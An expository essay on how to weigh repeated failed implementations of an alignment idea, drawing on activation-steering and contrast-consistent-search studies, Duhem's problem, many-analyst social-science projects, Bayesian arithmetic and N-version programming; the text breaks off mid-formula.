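# What several independent implementations show about an alignment idea

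## What counts as one idea, one implementation and an independent attempt?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In much of this work, a researcher proposes a method, such as a way to make a model more truthful or to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor, and a team builds it and measures how well it works. Many such attempts fail, and it can be hard to tell from a single failure whether the proposal was wrong or the team built or tested it badly. Results from several teams can help separate these explanations, but how much they help depends on what the teams had in common. Weak-to-strong training, sparse autoencoders and debate are three proposals with enough separate implementations to examine this closely.

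The *idea* is the general claim under test. An *implementation* is one concrete version of it, with its own code, models, data, tuning and measure of success. A *negative result* is a finding that an implementation did not beat a stated baseline or reach a stated threshold.

### A method that stopped winning

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind tried to make models more truthful by training such vectors with a procedure called BiDPO. They trained on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The vector raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 percentage points on the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. Putting the same 256 questions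 into the prompt as worked examples raised accuracy by only 4 points.

Then Google updated the model. The vector still worked about as well as before, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%. But prompting with 256 examples now reached 95%, and the team ended the project.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected well-optimised standard training to be hard to beat, and Turner conceded that Greenblatt had predicted the outcome better. But Kurzeja and Turner were still excited about a conditional form of steering, and they doubted that TruthfulQA measured truthfulness.

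Part of the disagreement is about which claim was being tested. A steering vector raised TruthfulQA scores on both versions of the model, but it did not beat a good prompt on the second. Whether some steering method can beat a good prompt remained open. Counting attempts at an idea therefore requires first stating how general the idea is, because the same experiment can show that a narrow claim fails while providing little evidence about a broad one.

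A second case shows how much the levels can diverge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model knows without labelled answers. It pairs each question with a "yes" and a "no" answer and trains a simple classifier on the model's activations, requiring the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, meet this requirement. In their experiments, the classifier tended to find the most prominent feature. When they appended "banana" to half the pairs and "shed" to the other half, it often learned to detect which word had been added.

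When polled on the implications, the team was more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search would not directly help alignment, but only about 70% confident of the same for the wider class of unsupervised consistency methods. The gap is reasonable because the proof applies to one training objective, however it is tuned, while a method with a stricter consistency condition might avoid the problem. The proof establishes only that misleading classifiers exist, so it took experiments to show that training the simple classifiers used in practice produces them.

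### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the underlying difficulty for physics. No hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. The physicist joins it to many others, about the instruments as well as the phenomenon, and derives the prediction from the whole group. Write I for the idea and A₁, A₂, … Aₙ for everything else the prediction needs. If I and all the A's together imply success, and success does not come, then logic gives only this:

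not (I and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

At least one member of the group is false. The experiment leaves open which.

Duhem's example was an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarised light. Franz Neumann had held that the vibrations in such light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams should produce light and dark bands. None appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his prediction also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by using potential energy as the measure instead. His objection concerned the measure of success, as does the doubt about TruthfulQA. Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who must infer the ailment from the whole patient, rather than to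 a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart.

Philosophers call the other members of the group *auxiliary assumptions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls the resulting freedom to blame one of them instead of the hypothesis "holist underdetermination". This freedom has limits, and Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argued against the common reading that Duhem's point lets anyone save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. Blaming the tuning, for instance, is a claim that someone can test by retuning.

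A typical alignment experiment rests on at least five auxiliary assumptions, and the steering work puts every one of them under strain.

- The code faithfully carries out the method. The BiDPO team found that faults in the software beneath its experiments had partly compromised some results.
- The team tuned the method enough. BiDPO's performance depended heavily on the size of the vector and the learning rate, so a less patient team could have got a failure out of the same method.
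- The models suit the method. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, took three steering methods that earlier studies had shown on a handful of models and tried them on up to 36 models from 14 families. Results varied substantially.
- The measure is valid. On a second benchmark, BiDPO had seemed to raise accuracy at spotting made-up answers from 25% to 56%. The answer labels turned out to be reversed.
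- The baseline is fair. *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, found that plain prompting outperformed all the existing ones, and *On representation steering* (2025) advises researchers always to start with a simple prompting baseline.

False auxiliary assumptions can produce successes as easily as failures. BiDPO's early win was largely due to the use of a model that learned poorly from examples in its prompt, which weakened the methods BiDPO was compared with.

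### Five ways of trying again

If a failure might lie in any of these assumptions, the natural response is to try again with some of them changed. Researchers don't agree on what to call such repeats. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions of "reproducibility", "replication" and related terms, and some authors use the two words in opposite senses. In the social sciences, WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses "reproducibility" for the same analysis of the same data, "robustness" for other analyses of the same data, and "replicability" for new data. Because usage varies this much, it is safer to ask what each repeat changed than to rely on its label.

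| The new attempt… | Varies | Keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| reruns the same code | random seed, hardware, the people running it | code, tuning choices, models, data, measure, baseline |
| rewrites the same method | code, and tuning details missing from the description | the method; usually models, data, measure and baseline |
| reanalyses the same data | statistical choices, sometimes the scoring | everything up to the raw results |
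| builds a variant | the method's design, its code and tuning | the broader idea; often the benchmark and baseline |
| designs a new test of the idea | data and measure, often models and baseline | the idea; sometimes the methods too |

Rerunning code helps check whether a result was a fluke. In machine learning, chance can have a very large effect on results. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment with 16 training runs of one small neural network that differed only in their random seeds, where accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Rerunning doesn't check for bugs, though, because any bug in the code is there in every run.

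Rewriting a method from its description does expose bugs, but *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Desai et al., 2024) describes such work as labour-intensive and highly understudied. It reports that one researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded for 63.5%. Presumably some of the other papers were wrong and some just left out something essential, but the percentage doesn't show how many failures had each cause.

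Reanalysis keeps the whole experiment fixed. The Max Planck Institute's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026) describes a project in which nearly 500 analysts examined the same datasets and frequently reached different conclusions. Their disagreement could only have come from choices made after the data were collected.

Later work tested variants of steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) observes that a prompt strongly affects some words of a model's answer and barely affects others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength everywhere. Its variant learns how strongly to steer at each word by imitating the effect of a prompt, and it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, so BiDPO's loss to prompting had not settled the broad claim. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026)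 introduces a variant that removes incidental features, such as topic, from the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 80.3 against prompting's 58.7 on a TruthfulQA measure that combines truthfulness with informativeness, but 0.78 against 0.97 on AxBench, where the scale runs from 0 to 2. Whether this method beat prompting on the same model therefore depended on the benchmark. The prompt was also a short instruction, which is much easier to beat than the 256 worked examples that outperformed BiDPO.

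*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is a new test of an old idea, that models can be made to give truthful answers without reliable labels. It applies contrast-consistent search and several rival methods to new, harder datasets: some with prominent features unrelated to truth, some with almost no examples of one class, and some that mix mathematics with political questions that have no factual answer. No method did reliably well on all three kinds. Some of the same methods score highly on mathematics problems under ideal conditions, so the earlier successes depended on an assumption about the data.

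Desai and colleagues propose that when repeats conflict, those that change more should generally take precedence. This is sound advice for successes, because a finding that holds up with new code, new data and a new measure has passed a demanding test. But it is poor advice for failures, because every change brings in new auxiliary assumptions, and when an attempt changes everything at once, nobody can trace why it failed. A failed rewrite on the original model and benchmark tests the idea less broadly, but the failure has far fewer possible causes.

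### Three kinds of negative result

Some failed attempts measure an effect accurately and find almost none. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 published claims. The median study had 99.6% power, which means a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported, if it existed. 151 claims held up. Most of the 123 failures are strong evidence against effects as large as the original ones, though smaller effects may exist.

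A noisy estimate, by contrast, is compatible with both success and failure. BiDPO's final loss on TruthfulQA, 92.6% to 95%, is an example. The team's validation and test sets held 256 and 304 questions, so the 2.4-point gap amounts to six or seven answers. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, their difference has a standard error of about two points, which makes the result closer to a draw than a loss. The case for stopping rested on the broader pattern, since the vector had also stopped improving free-form answers, and an internal client who had once preferred the steered model now preferred a prompted one.

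Some builds never work. The training run that reached 8.6% accuracy is an example, and it is not evidence against a network that reached 99.0% with another seed. Experiments can fail in the same way. Farquhar's team tried to show contrast-consistent search picking up the beliefs of a simulated person, and got inconsistent classifiers with low accuracy. Most of the team stayed 90 to 95% confident that the effect was real, because they thought the results were too messy to count against it. Such reasoning can be good judgement or an excuse, and the way to tell is to run a *positive control*, a case in which the method is known to work. A team that succeeds there has shown that it could have detected success, so its failure elsewhere deserves more weight.

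### Independence is about reasons for failure

Two attempts are *independent* if, for someone who already knew whether the idea was sound, news that one had failed would not change the odds that the other fails. In symbols, for a sound idea:

P(B fails | A fails, idea sound) = P(B fails | idea sound)

and likewise for an unsound one. The condition about already knowing matters. If an idea is unsound, attempts at it will tend to fail together, and that shared fate is exactly what a researcher hopes to detect. The trouble comes from a *shared flaw*, a fault in something several attempts have in common, which can sink them all even when the idea is sound. Any calculation of how much a further failure should count depends on how likely such flaws are.

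*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested in the 1980s whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, six programs never failed and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

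The students had not copied from one another, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. They had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For example, one condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which happens at either of two angles, and more than one programmer forgot the same one. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the common faults.

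Explanations for this differ. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of an ambiguous specification among the causes. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the study with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and traced many to hard or unclear passages in the specification. Implementations of an alignment method can also share a flaw, either because the method has a step that most people get wrong or because the paper everyone works from omits an important detail.

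Alignment teams also share things that the students did not choose, such as open models and popular benchmarks. Heyman and Vandeputte work at a different institution from Xenos and colleagues, and the two teams designed quite different methods. Their code and tuning may be nearly independent, but both teams scored their methods on AxBench, so a defect in AxBench would distort both results. A team that reran its own method on another model and another benchmark could remove more shared flaws than a second team that downloaded the first team's setup. Software engineers can run two programs on a million test cases and measure how often they fail together. An alignment idea usually gets only a handful of attempts, so researchers have to judge their independence by listing what the attempts share.

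## What happens when many research teams tackle the same question?

Alignment teams rarely test the same idea under comparable conditions, but social scientists have organised studies in which many teams tackle the same question. In a *many-analyst study*, separate teams analyse the same data to answer the same question. In a *many-design study*, each team designs its own experiment to test the same hypothesis, which is closer to how alignment researchers build their own versions of an idea. Because the organisers collect every team's answer, including disappointing ones, these studies show how much capable researchers disagree when no results are withheld.

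### One dataset, many analysts

For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 research teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs. Each team chose its own statistical model and covariates, which are the other factors, such as a player's position, that a model adjusts for.

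Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and the other nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned.

That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, had 95% confidence intervals that extended to 11 and 79, so those teams learned very little about the size of the effect. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. Still, some of the disagreement was real. One team's interval ran from 1.20 to 1.21 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72, and they can't both be right if the teams were estimating the same thing.

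Differences in ability did not explain the spread. The nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials found a significant effect somewhat more often than the rest (78% against 68%), but they disagreed with one another about as much as the other teams did. Neither other analysts' ratings of a team's approach nor the team leader's initial opinion about referees predicted the team's result.

Adjusting for a player's league or club did seem to matter. Ten teams had done this, and one team leader's preliminary reanalysis suggested that it might explain why some teams found nothing. Other analysts questioned the adjustment because the dataset listed only each player's current league and club, while the red cards covered whole careers. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without it and let them revise their answers. By then, all the teams had also reviewed one another's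 methods. The published results are therefore less independent than the teams' first answers.

Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), objected that the question was vague enough for teams to estimate different quantities. A team can find out whether darker-skinned players get more red cards by simply comparing the rates, but to find out whether referees are biased, it has to adjust for differences in how players behave. The analysts seem to have recognized this difference. At the end of the project, 78% agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown, while the average analyst slightly disagreed that referee bias was the likely cause.

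A later project, led by Martin Schweinsberg, left even more for the analysts to decide. They received nearly four million words from an online academic forum and tested, among other things, whether higher-status participants are more verbose. According to Times Higher Education's *Academic conclusions differ wildly even on same data, study finds* (2021), some analysts measured status by job rank and others by citations, and "verbose" could mean writing long comments or writing many. Horizons' *Same data, different conclusions* reports that 27% of the analysts found support for the hypothesis and 20% found the reverse. A professor who writes long comments but few of them is verbose by only one of these measures, so both groups could have been right about what they measured.

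### Small differences and opposite verdicts

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used survey data from 31 countries, and some reached separate verdicts for the number of immigrants in a country and for the change in that number. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 verdicts, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

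The organisers then tried to work out why the teams' results differed. They identified 107 features of the analyses and the teams, from the choice of survey question to the software, and used them to predict the numerical results, but 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. Breznau and his co-authors concluded that analysts make hundreds of small decisions, many without noticing, and that these add up to "a hidden universe of uncertainty".

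Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, found much less disagreement to explain. In 90% of the estimates, a one-unit rise in immigration went with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation, in either direction. The usual benchmark for a "small" effect is more than five times as large. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, so even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Sorting the estimates into significant and non-significant therefore made very similar numbers look like conflicting findings. The similarity of the estimates may also be why the 107 features predicted so little, since much of the remaining variation could have been ordinary statistical error.

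*Reply to Mathur et al* (Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, 2023) accepts that the organisers should have paid more attention to effect sizes, and adds that the teams had made the same mistake. The more often a team found a statistically significant result in the predicted direction, the more likely it was to declare the hypothesis supported, however small the effects. The critics were right about the numbers, but the teams did reach conflicting verdicts.

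Something similar can happen in alignment research when a team asks only whether a method beat its baseline. If the margin is as narrow as the one by which BiDPO ultimately lost to prompting, two teams could get nearly the same scores and publish opposite conclusions.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, raised the same kind of objection as Auspurg and Brüderl. The immigration study had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering matters as different as jobs, health care and housing, so Engzell thought the teams were testing several hypotheses. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in the social sciences, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best possible test. This is a fair defence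 of the study's design, but it doesn't answer Engzell's objection, because part of the spread in results still came from how loosely the question was defined.

Other fields have produced similar results. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024) reports a finance study involving 164 teams. Breznau and colleagues list it among the projects that found large variation and had little success in explaining it. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project where 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging dataset, and no two teams prepared the images in the same way.

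### A hundred published claims

The organisers of these projects may have picked questions on which analysts were bound to disagree. To find out how typical such disagreement is, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and many colleagues took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). From each study they chose one claim that rested on a statistically significant result. They recruited 457 analysts (the "nearly 500" mentioned earlier), who carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five for each claim.

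Each analyst worked alone with the original data and article, and had two tasks. The first was to run whatever analyses seemed appropriate and reach a single conclusion about the claim. The second was to produce one estimate that the organisers could compare with the published one. For this second task, analysts sometimes received instructions, such as which cases to exclude, but they still chose the statistical approach themselves. Where possible, the organisers converted the estimates to Cohen's d, which expresses effect size in standard deviations. They counted an estimate as the same if it was within 0.05 of the original.

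| Test of agreement with the original study | Share of individual reanalyses that passed | Share of studies in which every reanalysis passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Estimate within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

About 34% of the individual estimates closely matched the original, and in about 34% of the studies every analyst endorsed the original claim. The two figures match by coincidence. About three in four reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Nearly all the rest found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% of the total found an effect in the opposite direction. A press release about the project, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), wrongly stated that the analysts' conclusions were "completely different from those of the original researchers".

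Conclusions agreed far more often than estimates because the test for estimates was strict. The median effect in the original studies was 0.43. An analyst who got 0.33 would fail the first test in the table but could still correctly report that the data supported the claim. The immigration study had the opposite pattern, with similar estimates but very different conclusions. The patterns differ because estimates well away from zero can vary a good deal without changing the conclusion, while a slight shift near zero can reverse it.

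Agreement also depended heavily on the claim. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, all five would reach it in about 22% of studies. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend much more on who does the work. Nearly half of the experimental claims had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the greater control in an experiment leaves analysts with fewer choices.

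As in the football study, expertise made no visible difference. Analysts who rated themselves as experts departed from the original estimates about as often as the others, although few analysts rated their expertise low. Claims from studies with large samples held up no better. Evaluators checked whether the analyses were statistically acceptable and did not find that poor practice explained the disagreement.

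The reanalyses tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. Selection probably also contributed, because the organisers took only claims with a significant result, and a result that had to be large enough to qualify will often shrink when someone analyses the data differently.

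Several features of the project may have kept disagreement below the level in research generally. The organisers dropped studies whose original results they could not reproduce, and claims too ambiguous to tie to a single statistical test. Dropping the ambiguous claims answers part of the objection about vague questions, though Aczel and colleagues still think that loosely worded claims contributed to the spread. The analysts had also read the original article and may have followed its approach. On the other hand, some may have wanted to find something new, and some analyses that departed from the original may simply have been worse.

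The organisers deliberately compromised by showing analysts the original article. Hiding the original analysis would have made the analysts' decisions more independent, but many articles mix theory with statistics, so removing the statistics would have damaged the account of the theory. The organisers decided that misunderstanding the claim was the greater danger. Anyone who reimplements an alignment method has to make the same choice, because the original paper and code help a new team build the right thing but also make it more likely to copy unchecked decisions.

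### When every team designs its own experiment

Analysts start work after someone else has chosen the participants, materials and measurements. In a many-design study, the teams also make some of those choices.

Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, asked 15 teams to design studies on five research questions about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition (mental processes that people are not aware of). The organisers then recruited more than 15,000 people in two separate samples and randomly assigned each person to one version of each study. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so large differences between versions must come from the materials.

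For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. This conflict is more serious than the one over red cards, where the teams disagreed only about whether they had found an effect. If two of these teams had worked alone, each could have published a significant result that contradicted the other's, without either making a statistical error. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach on a larger scale, testing a single question with 45 experimental designs.

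Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared these projects with other kinds of repeated study. Their subject is heterogeneity, the variation in results between attempts beyond what sampling error explains. They divide it by source:

- Population heterogeneity appears when laboratories run the same experiment on different groups of people.
- Design heterogeneity appears when different experiments test one hypothesis on people from the same population.
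- Analytical heterogeneity appears when different analysts work on the same data.

To cover the variation between attempts, a study's standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, would have to be multiplied by an estimated median of 1.08 for populations, 3.36 for designs and 4.08 for analyses. Repeating an experiment with different participants typically changed little, while giving the design or the analysis to another team added far more uncertainty than the original study would have reported.

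The exact figures are uncertain. The figure for populations rests on 70 estimates, but the figure for designs comes from only two projects and the figure for analyses from three. The football study had a factor of 12.69, which fell to 2.72 when Holzmeister's team removed two outliers. Most of the laboratories tested students in Western countries, who may be unusually alike. The factor also compares variation with sampling error, so the same variation looks larger in a bigger study.

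Comparing the variation in absolute terms avoids that last problem, but this is possible only for populations and designs. The typical standard deviation of true effects, in units of Cohen's d, was 0.06 between populations and 0.23 between designs. Experimental design therefore still mattered much more than population, at least in these studies.

Variation of this size makes a single positive result weaker evidence. In an example from Holzmeister and colleagues, a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and a study has a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Without heterogeneity, a significant result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 88.5%. If the real uncertainty is twice what the study reports, the probability that the hypothesis holds on average across populations, designs and analyses rises to only 49.2%.

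### How far this applies to alignment

The strongest lesson for alignment is that when one implementation of a method fails, another reasonable version may well behave differently. A team building a method makes many design choices, including how to train the model and how to measure success, and choices of this kind turned positive effects into negative ones in Landy's project. The finding that populations matter little is harder to apply to alignment, because the nearest equivalent of a new population is a new model, and the results of steering varied substantially between models.

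Agreement between analysts shows only that a conclusion does not depend on the choice of analysis. The football data contained no direct record of how the players had behaved, so no team could fully separate biased refereeing from differences in conduct, and more teams would not have helped. Steering teams that all use AxBench likewise share its limitations. A many-design study removes more of these shared flaws, but the organisers may still give every team the same participants and the same method of analysis.

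Builders also differ in skill and effort, and this probably matters more in alignment than it did in these studies. An analyst who chooses a poor statistical model may get an estimate that is too high or too low, but a builder who tunes a method badly will usually get a score that is too low. The average of several attempts can therefore underestimate what the idea can do, although some faults inflate scores, as the reversed answer labels did for BiDPO.

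Although expertise and quality ratings did not predict results, coding mistakes may still have affected them. The evaluators in Aczel's project judged descriptions of the analyses and their results, and did not check whether the code matched the descriptions. In the immigration study, the organisers did rerun the code. Some teams' results failed to reproduce because of coding mistakes or because the code did not match the model the team had intended, and some of those teams' conclusions changed as a result. Faults like these are a common reason machine learning methods fail, and a reader of the finished paper may have no way to see them.

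Alignment researchers also often ask whether any version of a method works, which an average doesn't show. The organisers of a many-design study want to know whether a hypothesis holds across all reasonable designs, so they give weight to every design, including the ones that failed. Someone developing an alignment method may need only one version that works, so a single success that survives careful checking can outweigh a dozen failures. The average matters again if many developers will build the method themselves, since it indicates what a typical team can expect.

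Finally, Breznau and colleagues promised authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, and published how many teams had dropped out. Alignment researchers, by contrast, decide for themselves whether to write up a failed attempt, so a reader who finds three published failures of an idea, or three successes, usually doesn't know how many other teams tried it.

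## How much does each further failure count against the idea?

Suppose for now that a reader knows about every attempt at an idea, and that every attempt failed. How far the reader's belief in the idea should fall depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand, how often teams manage to build a working version of a sound idea, and how likely it is that all the attempts had the same fault. The reader can calculate the drop from estimates of these three quantities using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The estimates below are invented, but they show how much each quantity matters.

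### Repeated failure without a shared flaw

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds when the idea is sound and the attempts have no shared flaw. Then n independent attempts at a sound idea all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Assume for now that an attempt at an unsound idea never appears to succeed.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the idea is sound divided by the probability that it is unsound. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − p. With a prior probability of 0.5, the odds start at 1. If p is 0.4, one failure brings the odds to 0.6 and the probability to 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Five failures bring the odds to 0.6⁵, about 0.078, and the probability to about 0.072.

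These results depend heavily on p. If only one attempt in ten at a sound idea would succeed, five failures leave belief in the idea at 0.37, about where a single failure leaves it when p is 0.4. If four attempts in five would succeed, a single failure lowers it to 0.17. Two researchers who react differently to the same failures may just disagree about how hard the method is to get working. For a method as sensitive to tuning as BiDPO, a failure by a team that had barely tuned it would be weak evidence against the idea.

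### The limit set by a shared flaw

Now let s be the chance that the attempts have a shared flaw that sinks every one of them. If the flaw is present, all n attempts fail. If it is absent, they all fail only when each goes wrong for its own reasons. Together these give

P(all n fail | idea sound) = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as failures accumulate, but the first never changes. The table shows belief in the idea after n failures, again with a prior of 0.5 and p = 0.4.

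| Failures | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.390 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.356 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.311 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.095 | 0.233 |
| Lower limit | 0 | 0.091 | 0.231 |

When s, the chance of a shared flaw, is 0.3, belief in the idea never falls below 0.3/1.3, or 0.231, however many implementations fail. When s is 0.1, belief after ten failures is about 16 times higher than it would be if s were zero.

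After five failures with s = 0.3, there is a 74% chance that the idea is unsound, a 22% chance that it is sound but a shared flaw caused every failure, and a 4% chance that it is sound and the five attempts failed for separate reasons. A sixth failure in the same setup makes only the last explanation less likely, so the probability that the idea is sound falls only from 0.262 to 0.250. If the idea is sound, a sixth attempt without the shared flaw has a 40% chance of success, even if the flaw caused the first five failures. If that attempt fails too, the probability falls from 0.262 to 0.175.

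Finding out whether the flaw exists can be more informative than either. Belief falls to 0.072 if someone rules out the flaw, because the five failures then count in full, and returns to 0.5 if someone finds it, because the failures are then not evidence about the idea. A positive control can provide some of this information without a new implementation. If the teams run one that would expose the flaw half the time, and it gives the expected result, the chance of a flaw falls from 0.3 to about 0.18, and belief after the same five failures falls from 0.262 to 0.194.

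The lower limit is strict only if the flaw makes success impossible. If each attempt still has a 5% chance of success despite the flaw, belief in the idea keeps falling slowly and reaches 0.155 after ten failures.

### Successes that are not real

Unsound ideas sometimes appear to succeed because of faults like BiDPO's reversed answer labels. Let f be the chance that an attempt at an unsound idea produces a false success. A success now multiplies the odds by p/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − f).

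With p = 0.4, f = 0.05 and no shared flaw, each success multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 8, and each failure multiplies them by about 0.63. One success in five attempts therefore raises belief only from 0.50 to 0.56. The success alone would raise it to 0.89, but the four failures cancel most of that gain, because a sound idea should work in two of five attempts on average. Two successes in five would raise belief to 0.94.

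Better checking makes a lone success more informative. If checks reduce the false-success rate to 1%, one success in five attempts brings belief to 0.84. But one success in thirteen leaves belief at 0.09 if p is 0.4, because about five of the thirteen should have worked if the idea were sound. If p is 0.1, the same record gives 0.76. A single checked success can outweigh a dozen failures only if false successes are extremely rare or if a large majority of attempts at a sound idea would fail anyway. The calculation assumes that every attempt had the same chance. If the successful team tuned its method far more thoroughly than the others did, their failures count for much less against its version.

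### Attempts that nobody reports

Suppose five teams try an idea, one succeeds, and the four that fail publish nothing. With the 5% false-success rate, a reader who sees only the success would put the probability that the idea works at 0.89, when the full record supports 0.56. Unreported successes cause the opposite error. If the successful team's company keeps its method secret and the other four teams publish, a reader who sees only the failures would put the probability at 0.14.

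If teams always publish their successes, a team known to have finished its attempt but reported nothing must have failed. Its silence should lower the odds that the idea works as much as a published failure would, whatever share of failures goes unpublished. But a reader who doesn't know how many teams tried cannot adjust for unpublished failures.

Selection happens within teams too. A team that builds five independent versions of an unsound idea and reports only the best has a 23% chance of a false success, although its paper may describe a single attempt. With a sound idea, its chance of success also rises, from 40% to 92%, but a published success multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by about 4 instead of 8, taking belief to 0.80 rather than 0.89. A failure after the same search is stronger evidence against the idea than an ordinary failure because the team has effectively tried five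 times, although all five versions may share a flaw.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineering provides evidence on how often separate attempts fail together. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a vote decides the output. Few projects outside safety-critical systems used the method because writing every program several times is expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it.

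The voting scheme works well only if the versions seldom fail on the same input. In the experiment with 27 student programs, they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson calculated a test statistic of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the million test cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

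The faults that several programs shared were generally more obscure than the others. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when the computer rounds. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that compilers and tests catch most one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones. The same could happen to implementations of an alignment method. A team is likely to notice a typo that makes training collapse, but may never notice a misunderstanding that most people in the field share.

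Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment also showed a benefit from using several versions. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when the experimenters grouped the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

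Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never communicate should still fail together. Let q be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability q². Since q varies from one input to another, the chance of a joint failure on a random input is the average of q², which is

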